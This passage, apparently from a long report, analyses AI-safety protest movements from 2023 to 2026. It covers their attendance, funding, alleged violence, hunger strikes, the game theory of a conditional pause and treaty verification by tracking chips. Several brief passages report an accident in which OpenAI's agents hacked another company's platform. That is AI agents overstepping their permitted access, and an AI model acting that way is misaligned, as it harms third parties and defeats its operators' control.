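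Whether a speaker should withhold a warning that might provoke violence depends on whether the warning is true. A government that learns of a coming epidemic ought to announce it, even if the news might drive someone to attack a laboratory. If there is no epidemic, the announcement carries the same danger and saves nobody, however sincere the officials were. Much of the dispute about rhetoric therefore depends on the older dispute about whether AI could cause human extinction, and the behaviour of two young men is not evidence for either side of it.

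A group can warn that a technology may be fatal without calling a particular company a killer, and the warning is just as strong. In August 2025 Stop AI posted on X about a protest it had held at OpenAI the month before, with the slogans "OPENAI WILL KILL US ALL!!!" and "PROTEST OR DIE!!!" The second slogan is not a threat, since it refers to death caused by AI, but the first describes OpenAI as a killer.

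If warnings of extinction cause violence, people who attack AI companies should mention extinction more often than public complaints about AI do. Moreno-Gama's document fits this prediction, but a shooting in Indianapolis in the same month does not. An unknown gunman fired 13 shots at a politician's house and left a note that read "no data centers", according to Omni. Opposition to AI can evidently turn violent without fear of extinction, and three incidents are too few to tell which complaint is more dangerous.

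Violence should also increase as the warnings reach more people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts drew more than 170 million views, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. If one view in ten million led to an attack, there would be 17 attacks. Counting threats and attacks before and after his posts would test Weiss-Blatt's claim far better than the two cases can, although other alarming AI news that autumn would complicate the comparison.

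The two cases show that belief in extinction can accompany violence. They don't show how often it does, because reporters and police noticed these men for their alleged violence, and nobody has compared them with the many people who heard the same warnings and stayed peaceful. They also don't show what would have happened without the warnings. Moreno-Gama, who was ill, might have developed some other fear, or the fear of AI might have made his illness worse. The only violence anyone has alleged in Kirchner's case was against a colleague, in a quarrel about money.

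Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. On this view, ignoring people who fear AI is more dangerous than letting them speak, and peaceful groups make violence less likely. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said the group's organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

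Kirchner's impatience with slow progress fits Lubrano's account, but he had been heard more than most activists. Earlier that month his group had served a subpoena on Altman in front of a theatre audience. Moreno-Gama had found two groups that offered peaceful work, and his lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that his client had publicly advocated "peaceful measures". If peaceful organising keeps people from violence, it failed with these two. It may have worked for others, who would never have appeared in the news.

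### Press, police and later marches

Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. By the time she landed, people were asking her about it, and she told Goldman that she felt "smeared" by the connection. Reporters continued to make that connection. In July, according to Omni's summary, the Wall Street Journal covered Kirchner, the attack on Altman's home and the Indianapolis shooting in one story about increasingly radical activists. Omni wrote in its headline that activists were resorting to violence, although nobody knew whether the Indianapolis gunman was an activist. These articles are too few to show whether coverage as a whole became more hostile.

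Officials called the attack on Altman's home "planned and deliberate" and treated it as domestic terrorism, according to KPRC's *Houston-area man facing federal charges for attack targeting OpenAI founder Sam Altman* (2026). The following month, Wired's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where American police forces and federal agencies share intelligence. Wired found a national shift towards monitoring "anti-tech extremism", a category it considered worryingly broad.

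The attack was one cause of the effort, which also follows a presidential memorandum directing the Justice Department to target people with views deemed anti-American. How broad the category is matters more to the peaceful groups than where it came from, because nearly everyone who opposes AI does so lawfully. Police who look for extremists among AI's opponents will therefore mostly be watching people like Elmore's volunteers.

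The violence did not end the marches. About 400 people walked through San Francisco in July, three months after the attack. Some may have stayed away, and Sizemore said in April that members of Stop AI were anxious about being associated with it. But it is impossible to tell how many from attendance alone, especially after public interest in AI surged that autumn for unrelated reasons. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that AI's prominence in voters' minds rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. A march that grew after that could still have lost people who feared being linked to a firebombing.

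## PauseAI's national groups and the London marches

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, which rules out the kind of pressure Stop AI applied. It has tried to gain influence by founding groups in more countries and organizing bigger marches. Groups abroad could also help put pressure on foreign developers, because each can lobby its own government and picket companies that protesters elsewhere cannot reach.

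### From one picket to thirteen countries

After five people protested in Brussels in May 2023, PauseAI spread to new countries much faster than its protests grew. On 21 October 2023, PauseAI and its allies called protests at seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague and Melbourne. The announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, argued that money and intellectual support could not replace turning up in person. The next month, PauseAI protested outside Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting the first international summit on AI safety.

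The group also organised protests around later summits. On 13 May 2024, a week before a summit in Seoul, people protested in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway, by Gordon's count. PauseAI itself counted fourteen cities in twelve countries, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). About 20 people came in London. If that was typical, fewer than 300 people took part worldwide. In New York, the journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that most passers-by ignored the protest. A protest of twenty people in a single city rarely makes the news, but holding protests in many cities on the same day got the group an article in Time magazine.

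For the Paris summit of February 2025, PauseAI coordinated a larger protest that included Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the first time.

PauseAI then began to train organisers. About 60 volunteers from around the world came to its first conference, PauseCon, in London in June 2025. PauseAI UK says the event led the German group to organise a petition that 150 German professors signed, and led a volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, to start and pay for a second conference in Brussels.

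The Brussels conference took place from 21 to 23 February 2026. After two days of workshops, the organisers held a public meeting inside the European Parliament, where Stuart Russell spoke alongside Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped shape the EU's AI Act. Benifei argued that the code of practice under the Act could be extended to models that companies use only internally. That would close an important gap for people who fear loss of control, since a dangerous model could escape without ever being sold. PauseAI scheduled a one-hour demonstration outside the building that afternoon, with police permission and a large black box to represent AI that nobody understands. The group asked the EU to open negotiations on a global treaty.

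### Message, money and the American exception

PauseAI Global's March 2026 charter (PauseAI Global, 2026) describes a federation whose groups share a mission, values and a message but otherwise have "significant local autonomy". People in a city or country can start an informal local group if the national group or the global organising director approves. A national group, which PauseAI calls a chapter, has to show that it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together. In return, it gets more support, and it carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation. The global organisation coordinates international campaigns and can withdraw a national group's licence to use the name.

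This control over the name matters to PauseAI, which spent April 2026 explaining that it had nothing to do with a firebombing. It also helps keep the national groups committed to the same cause. Each group has reasons to adopt whatever complaint about AI is popular locally, and after a few years of that, PauseAI could have a dozen different causes.

PauseAI's global organisation had paid all of PauseAI UK's costs, about £100,000 a year. Under the federal model, national groups become separate legal entities and raise their own funds, while the global organisation provides initial money for new groups. PauseAI UK therefore had to support itself from the end of June 2026. On 5 June its director, Joseph Miller, a researcher who suspended a doctorate at Oxford to run the group, announced that it had no money beyond that month. Within a week he had raised about £5,000, enough for less than three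 weeks. The global organisation also expected to run out of money, in October, until a donation extended its funding by about two months.

PauseAI UK survived, protesting outside Downing Street in September and holding its largest march in November, though news reports on these protests don't mention who paid for them. By then it had far more potential supporters. A Guardian report, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *Pull the plug*, found that about 100 people a week volunteered for PauseAI after OpenAI's agents hacked another company's platform, twice as many as before. In the week of Jacob Coxon's warning, 681 people volunteered. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the campaign within days, which probably includes people who only signed a statement or joined a mailing list.

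Donors were slower to respond, at least according to Gates (2026), who argued in late November in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were still badly underfunded and needed money within weeks. Gates used to run such a group and wants others to give, so this is an advocate's judgement, but it fits PauseAI's finances. The organisation had raised $715,000 in total by December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

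PauseAI US is independent of the PauseAI federation. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, an appeal for donations, Elmore (2024) announced that the United States had recognised the group as a charity in its own right in December 2024. Another organisation, Manifund, had previously collected money on its behalf. PauseAI's website still lists the American group among its national chapters, but PauseAI UK describes it as fully independent, with only informal links to the others. The federation's rules on message and conduct therefore don't bind the group in the country where most of the leading AI companies are. Each organisation's actions also affect the other's reputation, because few voters or reporters who hear the name "PauseAI" will know that there are two organisations.

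### Where the groups are

PauseAI names leaders of groups in thirteen countries, including the United States. Longterm Wiki's list from spring 2026 has sixteen, and the Guardian reported seventeen that October.

| Region | Countries with a national group |
|---|---|
| Europe | Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom |
| North America | Canada, the United States (independent) |
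| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria |
| Oceania | Australia |

Italy, the Netherlands and Poland appear only on Longterm Wiki's list. Neither list includes any country in Asia or Latin America.

Protests have been easier to start than groups. Protesters in Brazil took part in 2024 and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025, but neither country appears on the lists of national groups. One determined person can hold a protest, whereas a group needs someone to keep it running. A group in one country also does not quickly lead to protests in neighbouring countries. Serbia has a group, but nobody had organised a protest against AI in neighbouring Croatia by the autumn of 2026, according to Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*.

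The gap in Asia showed in February 2026, when India hosted the next AI summit. PauseAI had organised street protests around the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. This time its campaign page, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, asked supporters to sign a petition and email their own country's officials. The page offered email tools for thirteen countries and promised one for Germany, but had none for India. Four days before the summit, the petition had 1,000 signatures, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026).

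On 20 February, members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of an opposition party, marched shirtless through an exhibition hall at the summit in New Delhi. Rediff's *Youth Congress workers' shirtless protest disrupts AI Summit* (2026) shows them carrying T-shirts printed with pictures of Narendra Modi and Donald Trump and slogans about a trade deal with the United States. The protest had nothing to do with AI risk, and PauseAI held its own demonstrations that month in Brussels and London.

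### The joint march of February 2026

PauseAI has held its largest protests in London. Alistair Stewart organised its first protest in the city, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, and Miller was the only other person who attended.

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google around King's Cross station. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. The marchers demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. Transformer estimated that the crowd peaked at 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day. Both figures may be right, since people came and went and Pull the Plug's count included an assembly after the march, where participants discussed their fears in small groups.

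PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the march with support from other groups. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd that people worried about safety, labour, art and democracy had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". The phrase was vague enough to suit marchers with different concerns. An illustrator had spent six hours sewing a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses. Many marchers brought up the water and energy that data centres consume. One speaker, an academic who had won a lawsuit against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

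Both groups had something to gain by joining forces. PauseAI UK says they turned out in equal numbers, so each alone would have drawn perhaps 150 people and less press attention. It also hopes that people who come because of their jobs will later take up its main concern. In its strategy, it calls job losses and autonomous weapons important in themselves, but also "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction".

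The alliance has a more practical difficulty, since either side could win without helping the other. If Parliament made AI companies pay artists and stopped them building data centres in Britain, many of Pull the Plug's supporters would be delighted, but developers would go on training more powerful models in Texas. A global pause on frontier models would leave today's image generators running and artists no better off. The groups can jointly ask companies to slow down as long as neither is offered a separate deal.

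They also disagree about tactics. Pull the Plug is willing to disrupt events to get attention. In autumn 2026, the Guardian followed four of its members to a hotel, where the four unfurled a banner at an AI industry dinner and shouted until staff wrestled them out. Another member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. The group has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, some of whom came from climate groups that blocked roads. An anonymous donor who works in the AI industry supports the group.

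Fournes told the Guardian that blocking roads was "extremely counterproductive", because it would let AI companies portray their opponents as criminals. He may be right about roads, though shouting at a dinner inconveniences far fewer people. His worry makes most sense for a coalition, because if Pull the Plug's members are arrested, reporters will call them anti-AI protesters, and the coverage will reflect on PauseAI's members too, even though PauseAI bans lawbreaking.

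### Two marches in the autumn

By autumn the groups were marching separately. PauseAI UK's supporters walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. Pull the Plug's march on 5 December started and finished in the same places, and reused the name of the joint event, March Against the Machines. News reports don't mention either group as an organiser of the other's march or explain why they marched separately. The groups need not have quarrelled, since two marches bring two rounds of publicity and people could attend both.

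The two marches did differ in their messages. In November the placards read "Just don't build AGI" and "AI is an extinction threat", according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). Yeni Şafak quoted three marchers, all of whom talked about human extinction. One, a 33-year-old named Chris, said experts were warning that strong superintelligence might be only one or two years away.

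In December the protesters carried puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In an interview for ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), a bookkeeper named Jacqueline complained about lost jobs, damaged farmland and wealth "concentrated at the top". Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported the march, Anews reported, and people came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff to oppose data centres near their homes. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, let people join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. It discussed surveillance, copyright and misinformation at some length but did not mention extinction.

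The invitation shows whom the organisers wanted to attract. That makes it better evidence than a few interviews, which cannot show what a whole crowd believed. Pull the Plug is joining an existing alliance of left-wing and environmental campaigns, whereas PauseAI UK wants to remain strictly non-partisan and appeal to people who have never protested before. PauseAI would like to keep supporters who fear extinction but vote Conservative, and who might feel out of place in an anti-racist or trade union bloc.

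The separate marches also suit the groups' different demands, since Britain could introduce Pull the Plug's "people-led regulation" by itself but could only help negotiate a global pause. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was already calling for urgent AI regulation after hackers used AI to attack the Department for Work and Pensions.

### Do the protests double every seven months?

In his June 2026 account of his first year leading PauseAI UK full-time, Miller wrote that attendance at the group's protests had doubled about every seven months, growth he called "(very) roughly exponential". He also described a future in which a million people march through Westminster and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations for a global pause.

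| Date | Attendance | Source | Time per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, probably May | 2 | Foot | |
| May 2024 | About 20 | Gordon | Under 4 months |
| June 2025 | Fewer than 50 | PauseAI UK | 10 months or more |
| February 2026 | About 300 | Transformer | About 3 months |
| November 2026 | About 1,000 | ETV Bharat | About 5 months |

A doubling time of seven months is a reasonable middle value for such uneven growth, and if anything a cautious one. Growth from 300 people in February to 1,000 in November is slightly more than a tripling in just under nine months, or one doubling about every five months. But the five figures give only four intervals, and the pace of growth differs between them by a factor of three or more, so a steady exponential trend would fit them badly, as would most other simple curves.

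The doubling time also depends heavily on the counts used. If 500 people came in February, as Pull the Plug estimated, one doubling took almost nine months. If PauseAI supplied only half of the 300 marchers and then brought 1,000 by itself in November, its following doubled about every three months. The November figure is uncertain too. ETV Bharat's "roughly 1,000" appeared two weeks later, in a report on a different march, while Anews and Yeni Şafak wrote of "hundreds". If that meant 600, the doubling time is again almost nine months. Miller's seven-month trend would have predicted about 700 people, which fits "hundreds" and is not very far from 1,000.

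The choice of protests is also a problem, because each of the last three rows is the largest protest PauseAI UK had held up to that date, so attendance can only rise from one to the next. The table omits the September protest at Downing Street because Foot gives no attendance for it. If that protest was much smaller than the February march, as one would expect on a Tuesday, a list of every protest would show much less steady growth.

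Growing from 1,000 marchers to a million takes almost ten doublings. Even if the trend is real, crowds that double every seven months would not reach a million until September 2032, nearly six years after the November protest. Doubling every five months would get them there in January 2031. The marchers think they have much less time. If superintelligence is two years away, as Chris feared, doubling every seven months would bring the crowd to about 11,000 by then.

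In Miller's plan, the march of a million people would follow a serious AI disaster, short of extinction, rather than result from the growth trend alone. PauseAI would announce it while millions of people were still frightened. Steady growth in the years before would ensure that there are organisers in place. This is more plausible than ten doublings in a row, but it means that today's attendance figures are weak evidence of whether a march will ever reach a million.

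The autumn of 2026 showed, on a small scale, how the public might respond to an AI disaster. Judging by the Guardian's figures, weekly volunteer sign-ups rose roughly fourteenfold, from about 50 before the summer to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The march two months later was about three times as large as February's. Signing up takes less effort than attending a march, and some of the fear had probably faded by November, so PauseAI might have to organise within days of a real disaster.

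Miller also explains why he thinks growth should continue. He assumes that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As AI improves, more people pass their threshold. This is a sensible model, but it doesn't by itself produce exponential growth. If the evidence rises by one standard deviation a year, starting when 0.13% of people are worried, that share rises to 2.3% after one year, 16% after two and 50% after three. The worried population grows seventeenfold in the first year, sevenfold in the second and only threefold in the third. For growth to stay exponential even for a while, the evidence would have to arrive faster and faster. Miller expects something like that because he thinks AI is improving exponentially, but evidence that alarms an expert may not reach the public at the same rate.

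Most people who worry about AI have never marched against it, so public worry is a poor guide to how many people will attend a protest. PauseAI UK accepts this and sees its job as turning existing concern into action.

A million marchers might not be enough either. In February 2003 about a million people, and by some estimates many more, marched through London against the coming invasion of Iraq, and British troops took part in the invasion the following month. Miller's other scenario needs far fewer people. In it, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, or about fifteen per constituency, would lobby every member of Parliament as the sugar industry lobbies the US Congress. Even if all the November marchers became volunteers, which they won't, the group would have to double in size a little over three times to reach 10,000. Regular lobbying takes much more commitment than a single march, but it gives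 politicians a reason to keep paying attention afterwards.

### What a group in another country can do

A national group's clearest advantage is that its members can vote, since a member of Parliament has more reason to meet a constituent than a foreign campaigner. In October 2025, PauseAI UK screened a documentary in Parliament about a proposed Californian AI law. The group helped bring about a parliamentary debate that December, and gathered more than 60 politicians' signatures for a letter to Google DeepMind. In 2026 it sought support for an amendment that would create a way to tell the government's AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. It also launched a campaign for a law on who pays when AI causes harm.

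These proposals are useful and a national parliament can pass them, but their national scope limits how far they can advance a pause. A reporting rule in Britain would not stop anyone from training a model. PauseAI UK defends such campaigns partly because they build its credibility with politicians, who might later support a treaty. The evidence for this so far is that politicians have come to meetings and signed letters.

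National groups can also reach American companies at their foreign offices. London is unusually good for this because it has Google DeepMind's headquarters and, according to PauseAI UK, the second-largest offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most other groups have fewer offices to target. PauseAI's volunteers in Kenya or Serbia can write to their own governments, but they have no major developer's headquarters to picket.

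National groups could also have influence in the countries that make AI chips, since PauseAI's proposed treaty would depend on tracking the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a group in the Netherlands could press for export rules that affect developers in many countries, including China. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced processors and memory chips that frontier models need, but PauseAI lists no group in either.

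Countries without leading AI developers could still call for negotiations, and a proposal from several of them might look less self-serving than one from Washington. The demonstration in Brussels aimed to bring this about. But the United States and China could ignore such a proposal. PauseAI's federation has no authority over the American group that shares its name, and it has no group in China.

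## From hunger strikes to marches for a US–China treaty

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London to get the company to promise to stop if its rivals did. Guido Reichstadter, who was awaiting trial over Stop AI's blockades, was already fasting outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Protesters can get an American company to make such a conditional promise without any protest in China. Fourteen months after the London strike began, Trazzi's supporters were marching for a treaty between the United States and China.

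### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter, then 45, stopped eating on 31 August and set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's building the next day, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to*. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. In 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Trazzi announced his own fast on 5 September, and Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to London to join him.

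Trazzi fainted, and on 11 September he stopped after about a week, on the advice of two doctors. Two days later, Sheremet was still on hunger strike after about a week, and Reichstadter after almost two weeks. Reichstadter said he would continue until Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed to meet him.

Reichstadter told Anthropic to stop endangering people's lives and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Trazzi asked for much less. He wanted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

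The strikers in the two cities coordinated loosely and spoke by video. Trazzi presented his fast as support for Reichstadter's. On one call, Reichstadter advised Sheremet on what to take while fasting, then told him the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people there. Reichstadter hoped to find ten people of integrity at Anthropic.

A prisoner on hunger strike can embarrass a government because the government is holding him and will have to answer for his death. Reichstadter could go home whenever he liked, so his fast could put pressure on Anthropic only through publicity or the consciences of its staff. Trazzi's demand suited this weak position better, because DeepMind could have agreed while giving up almost nothing and would have found a refusal awkward to explain.

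Reichstadter gave a letter for Amodei to a security guard on his first day. Anthropic had not responded publicly by the middle of the month. Hassabis eventually gave a journalist something like the answer Trazzi wanted. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by Robert Wright, who thought this was a pretty easy thing to say, since no one expected the others to agree soon. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards.

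There is no sign that the fasts led Chang to ask the question. Hassabis said only that he would advocate a pause, which is weaker than committing DeepMind to one. Still, he had accepted the principle in public, and the campaign could now ask other company heads whether they accepted it too.

### What a conditional pause can achieve

Trazzi asked for a conditional promise to pause. Whether a developer would keep such a promise depends on what it could gain by racing while its rival has stopped.

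Suppose two developers each choose to pause or to race. The table gives one developer's score for each outcome. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| The developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if the winner takes a great prize | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if the winner may lose control of its AI too | 2 | 1 |

In the case of the great prize, if the rival pauses, a side scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both sides race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because if one side keeps its promise, the other gains by breaking its own. A penalty can help. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and each one caught loses 3 points, the average penalty for cheating is 1.5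 points. Racing while the rival pauses is then worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 from pausing together, so the pause holds.

Suppose the winner is in danger too, so that racing alone scores only 2. A developer that is sure its rival has stopped will want to stop as well. But if it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing, so mutual fear can keep both racing even though neither wants to. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. If the developer thinks its rival will pause with probability q, it expects 3q from pausing and 1 + q from racing, so it should pause if q is above one half. Each side will stop without the threat of punishment if it can see that the other has really stopped.

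Good inspection can sometimes sustain a pause even in the prisoner's dilemma. If both sides choose again every year, each can resume work when it catches the other cheating. A side that cheats then gets 4 in the first year and 1 in every year after that, instead of 3 every year, so it is worse off by the end of the second year. But the threat of resuming work fails to deter cheating if one year of secret work could decide the race permanently, which is what people fear about superintelligence.

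### Which game the players think they are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a prisoner's dilemma because everyone might be safer slowing down together, but anyone who slowed alone risked defeat. That is also true of a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it knew that its rival had stopped.

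President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins," as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) Marchers in San Francisco disagreed, with a placard that read "In a race off a cliff no one wins." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, also disagrees. In its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty, MIRI argues that nobody has an interest in building superhuman machines that then go rogue.

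MIRI's starkest claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, goes further than the assurance game. If the claim is true, a developer loses nothing by pausing, even if its rival races. Leaders who race must therefore doubt the claim or think that they would be more careful than their rivals.

In the summer of 2026 the American companies began to describe an assurance game, in which each developer would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned in June that AI might soon develop its own successors. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, quotes the company's conclusion that if developers could verify one another's behaviour, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as the others did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*,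 described this as urging an industrywide pause, but Anthropic had asked only for the option to pause. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework that could slow development. The Decoder pointed out that they too wanted the ability to slow development, rather than a pause. Sam Altman said that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

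Not everyone believed them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." It also quotes critics who suspected the big companies of trying to shut out smaller competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it raised the idea of a pause.

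Sinofsky has a point, since OpenAI did pause some of its model training that summer, but it did so in response to an accident in which its agents hacked another company. In both games, a company that stops for good while its rivals continue gets the worst score, so refusing to stop alone does not show whether it would stop if the others did. Only a verified halt by its rivals would test that, and no such halt has ever happened.

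The scores also depend on what leaders believe. If protesters could persuade Trump and Xi Jinping that the winner would be in as much danger as the loser, the first game would turn into the second and a pause would need much less policing. Otherwise a pause needs penalties, which no company can impose on a foreign rival.

### How anyone could check

In both games, each side needs a way to see whether a rival is training. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral checks, backed by governments, that would hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. Most proposals, like PauseAI's, start with the chips. The full text of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), points out that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which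 use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could trace new chips from the factory, look for old ones through sales records and power consumption, and then check whether the chips were training a new model or just running an existing one.

Ideas are harder to count than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If inspectors began by monitoring every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, a year later they would have to monitor clusters of about five to catch equally capable models, and after two and a half years they would have to monitor single chips. A long pause that limited only chips would therefore become steadily harder to check, so MIRI wants to restrict some research as well.

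### Four marches in San Francisco

Trazzi went from fasting to organising marches under the name Stop the AI Race, the first on 21 March 2026. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) announced that about 140 people would march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to ask whether their heads would agree to a conditional pause. He explained that Anthropic had just dropped a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules.

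On 11 July a coalition of 13 groups marched past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trazzi had expected about 200 people. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cited the San Francisco Chronicle's figure of more than 200. Hunter (2026) reported "hundreds" in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, and Financial Express counted about 400. Trazzi relayed blogger Scott Alexander's guess that half the participants would come from the AI safety world and half from groups opposed to data centres.

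The novelist Robin Sloan, who marched that day and estimated the crowd in the low hundreds, would have stayed home if the theme had simply been that AI is bad. He came because the demand was specific and companies could conceivably meet it. This is only one marcher's reason, but it suggests that a modest demand can attract people whom a call for a ban would put off.

Trazzi announced the next march two days ahead, for the morning of Thursday 17 September. It coincided with Dreamforce, a technology conference that had brought about 43,000 people to the city, with Altman and Amodei among the speakers. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported "dozens" of marchers. They finished at City Hall, where they urged the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency.

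The fourth march, on Saturday 14 November, was part of an international day of protest. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco, according to La Nación, and set off behind a band.

| March in 2026 | Addressed to | Turnout in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | About 140 expected (Trazzi) |
| 11 July | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Over 200 (Hindustan Times) to about 400 (Financial Express) |
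| 17 September | City government | Dozens (Africanews) |
| 14 November | Trump and Xi | About 150 (La Nación) |

These figures show no clear growth. The September march is a poor guide because it was held on a Thursday morning at two days' notice, when few people could take time off. The November march was on a Saturday, after an autumn in which far more people had become alarmed about AI, yet it was still smaller than July's by every count. PauseAI UK's march in London a week later drew about 1,000 people by one estimate.

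The campaign had spread, though. Enikos reported that the organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities on 14 November, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. Clémence Peyrot of Pause IA put the Paris crowd at about 100. If the other eighteen rallies went ahead and each drew 20 people, as PauseAI's London protest had in May 2024, about 600 people took part in total, 50% more than the highest count for July.

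Some of those people might otherwise have marched in San Francisco. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had joined the March coalition there and was due to speak in July, but in November he was at the rally in Washington. But few supporters fly across the country to a march, so rallies elsewhere probably explain only a small part of the drop. They also gave the campaign a presence in more countries, which suited its new demand. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the San Francisco march, conceded that its message might sound like a whisper, but thought enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise.

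### From company heads to presidents

By the autumn, company heads had conceded much of what Trazzi had first asked them for. Amodei had signed the July petition and OpenAI had helped to word it. In September OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. (Alignment means making an AI's aims match those that people intend.)

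Trazzi objected that Anthropic had written only that it *expected* to pause under the right conditions, which is not a commitment. He was right, but even a firm commitment would have depended on what other developers did, as did every version of his demand. In July he had added China to the condition by name. As more company heads agreed with Trazzi, it became clearer that they could not deliver a pause by themselves, because a chief executive in San Francisco cannot negotiate with Xi or send inspectors to a Chinese data centre.

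Altman and Amodei had called for government intervention, but the federal government had not responded, so in September Trazzi asked San Francisco to enforce a pause. The city could do so only within its own boundaries.

The planned meeting between Trump and Xi offered protesters a better target. It was due to take place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and the marches took place five days earlier. Trazzi had asked Hassabis only for a conditional promise, but the marchers wanted the two presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence.

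### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI had already written such a treaty, which would start with the United States and China, with other countries joining later. News agency reports on the November marches dated it to May 2026, when MIRI published its short summary, but the full draft had appeared in November 2025.

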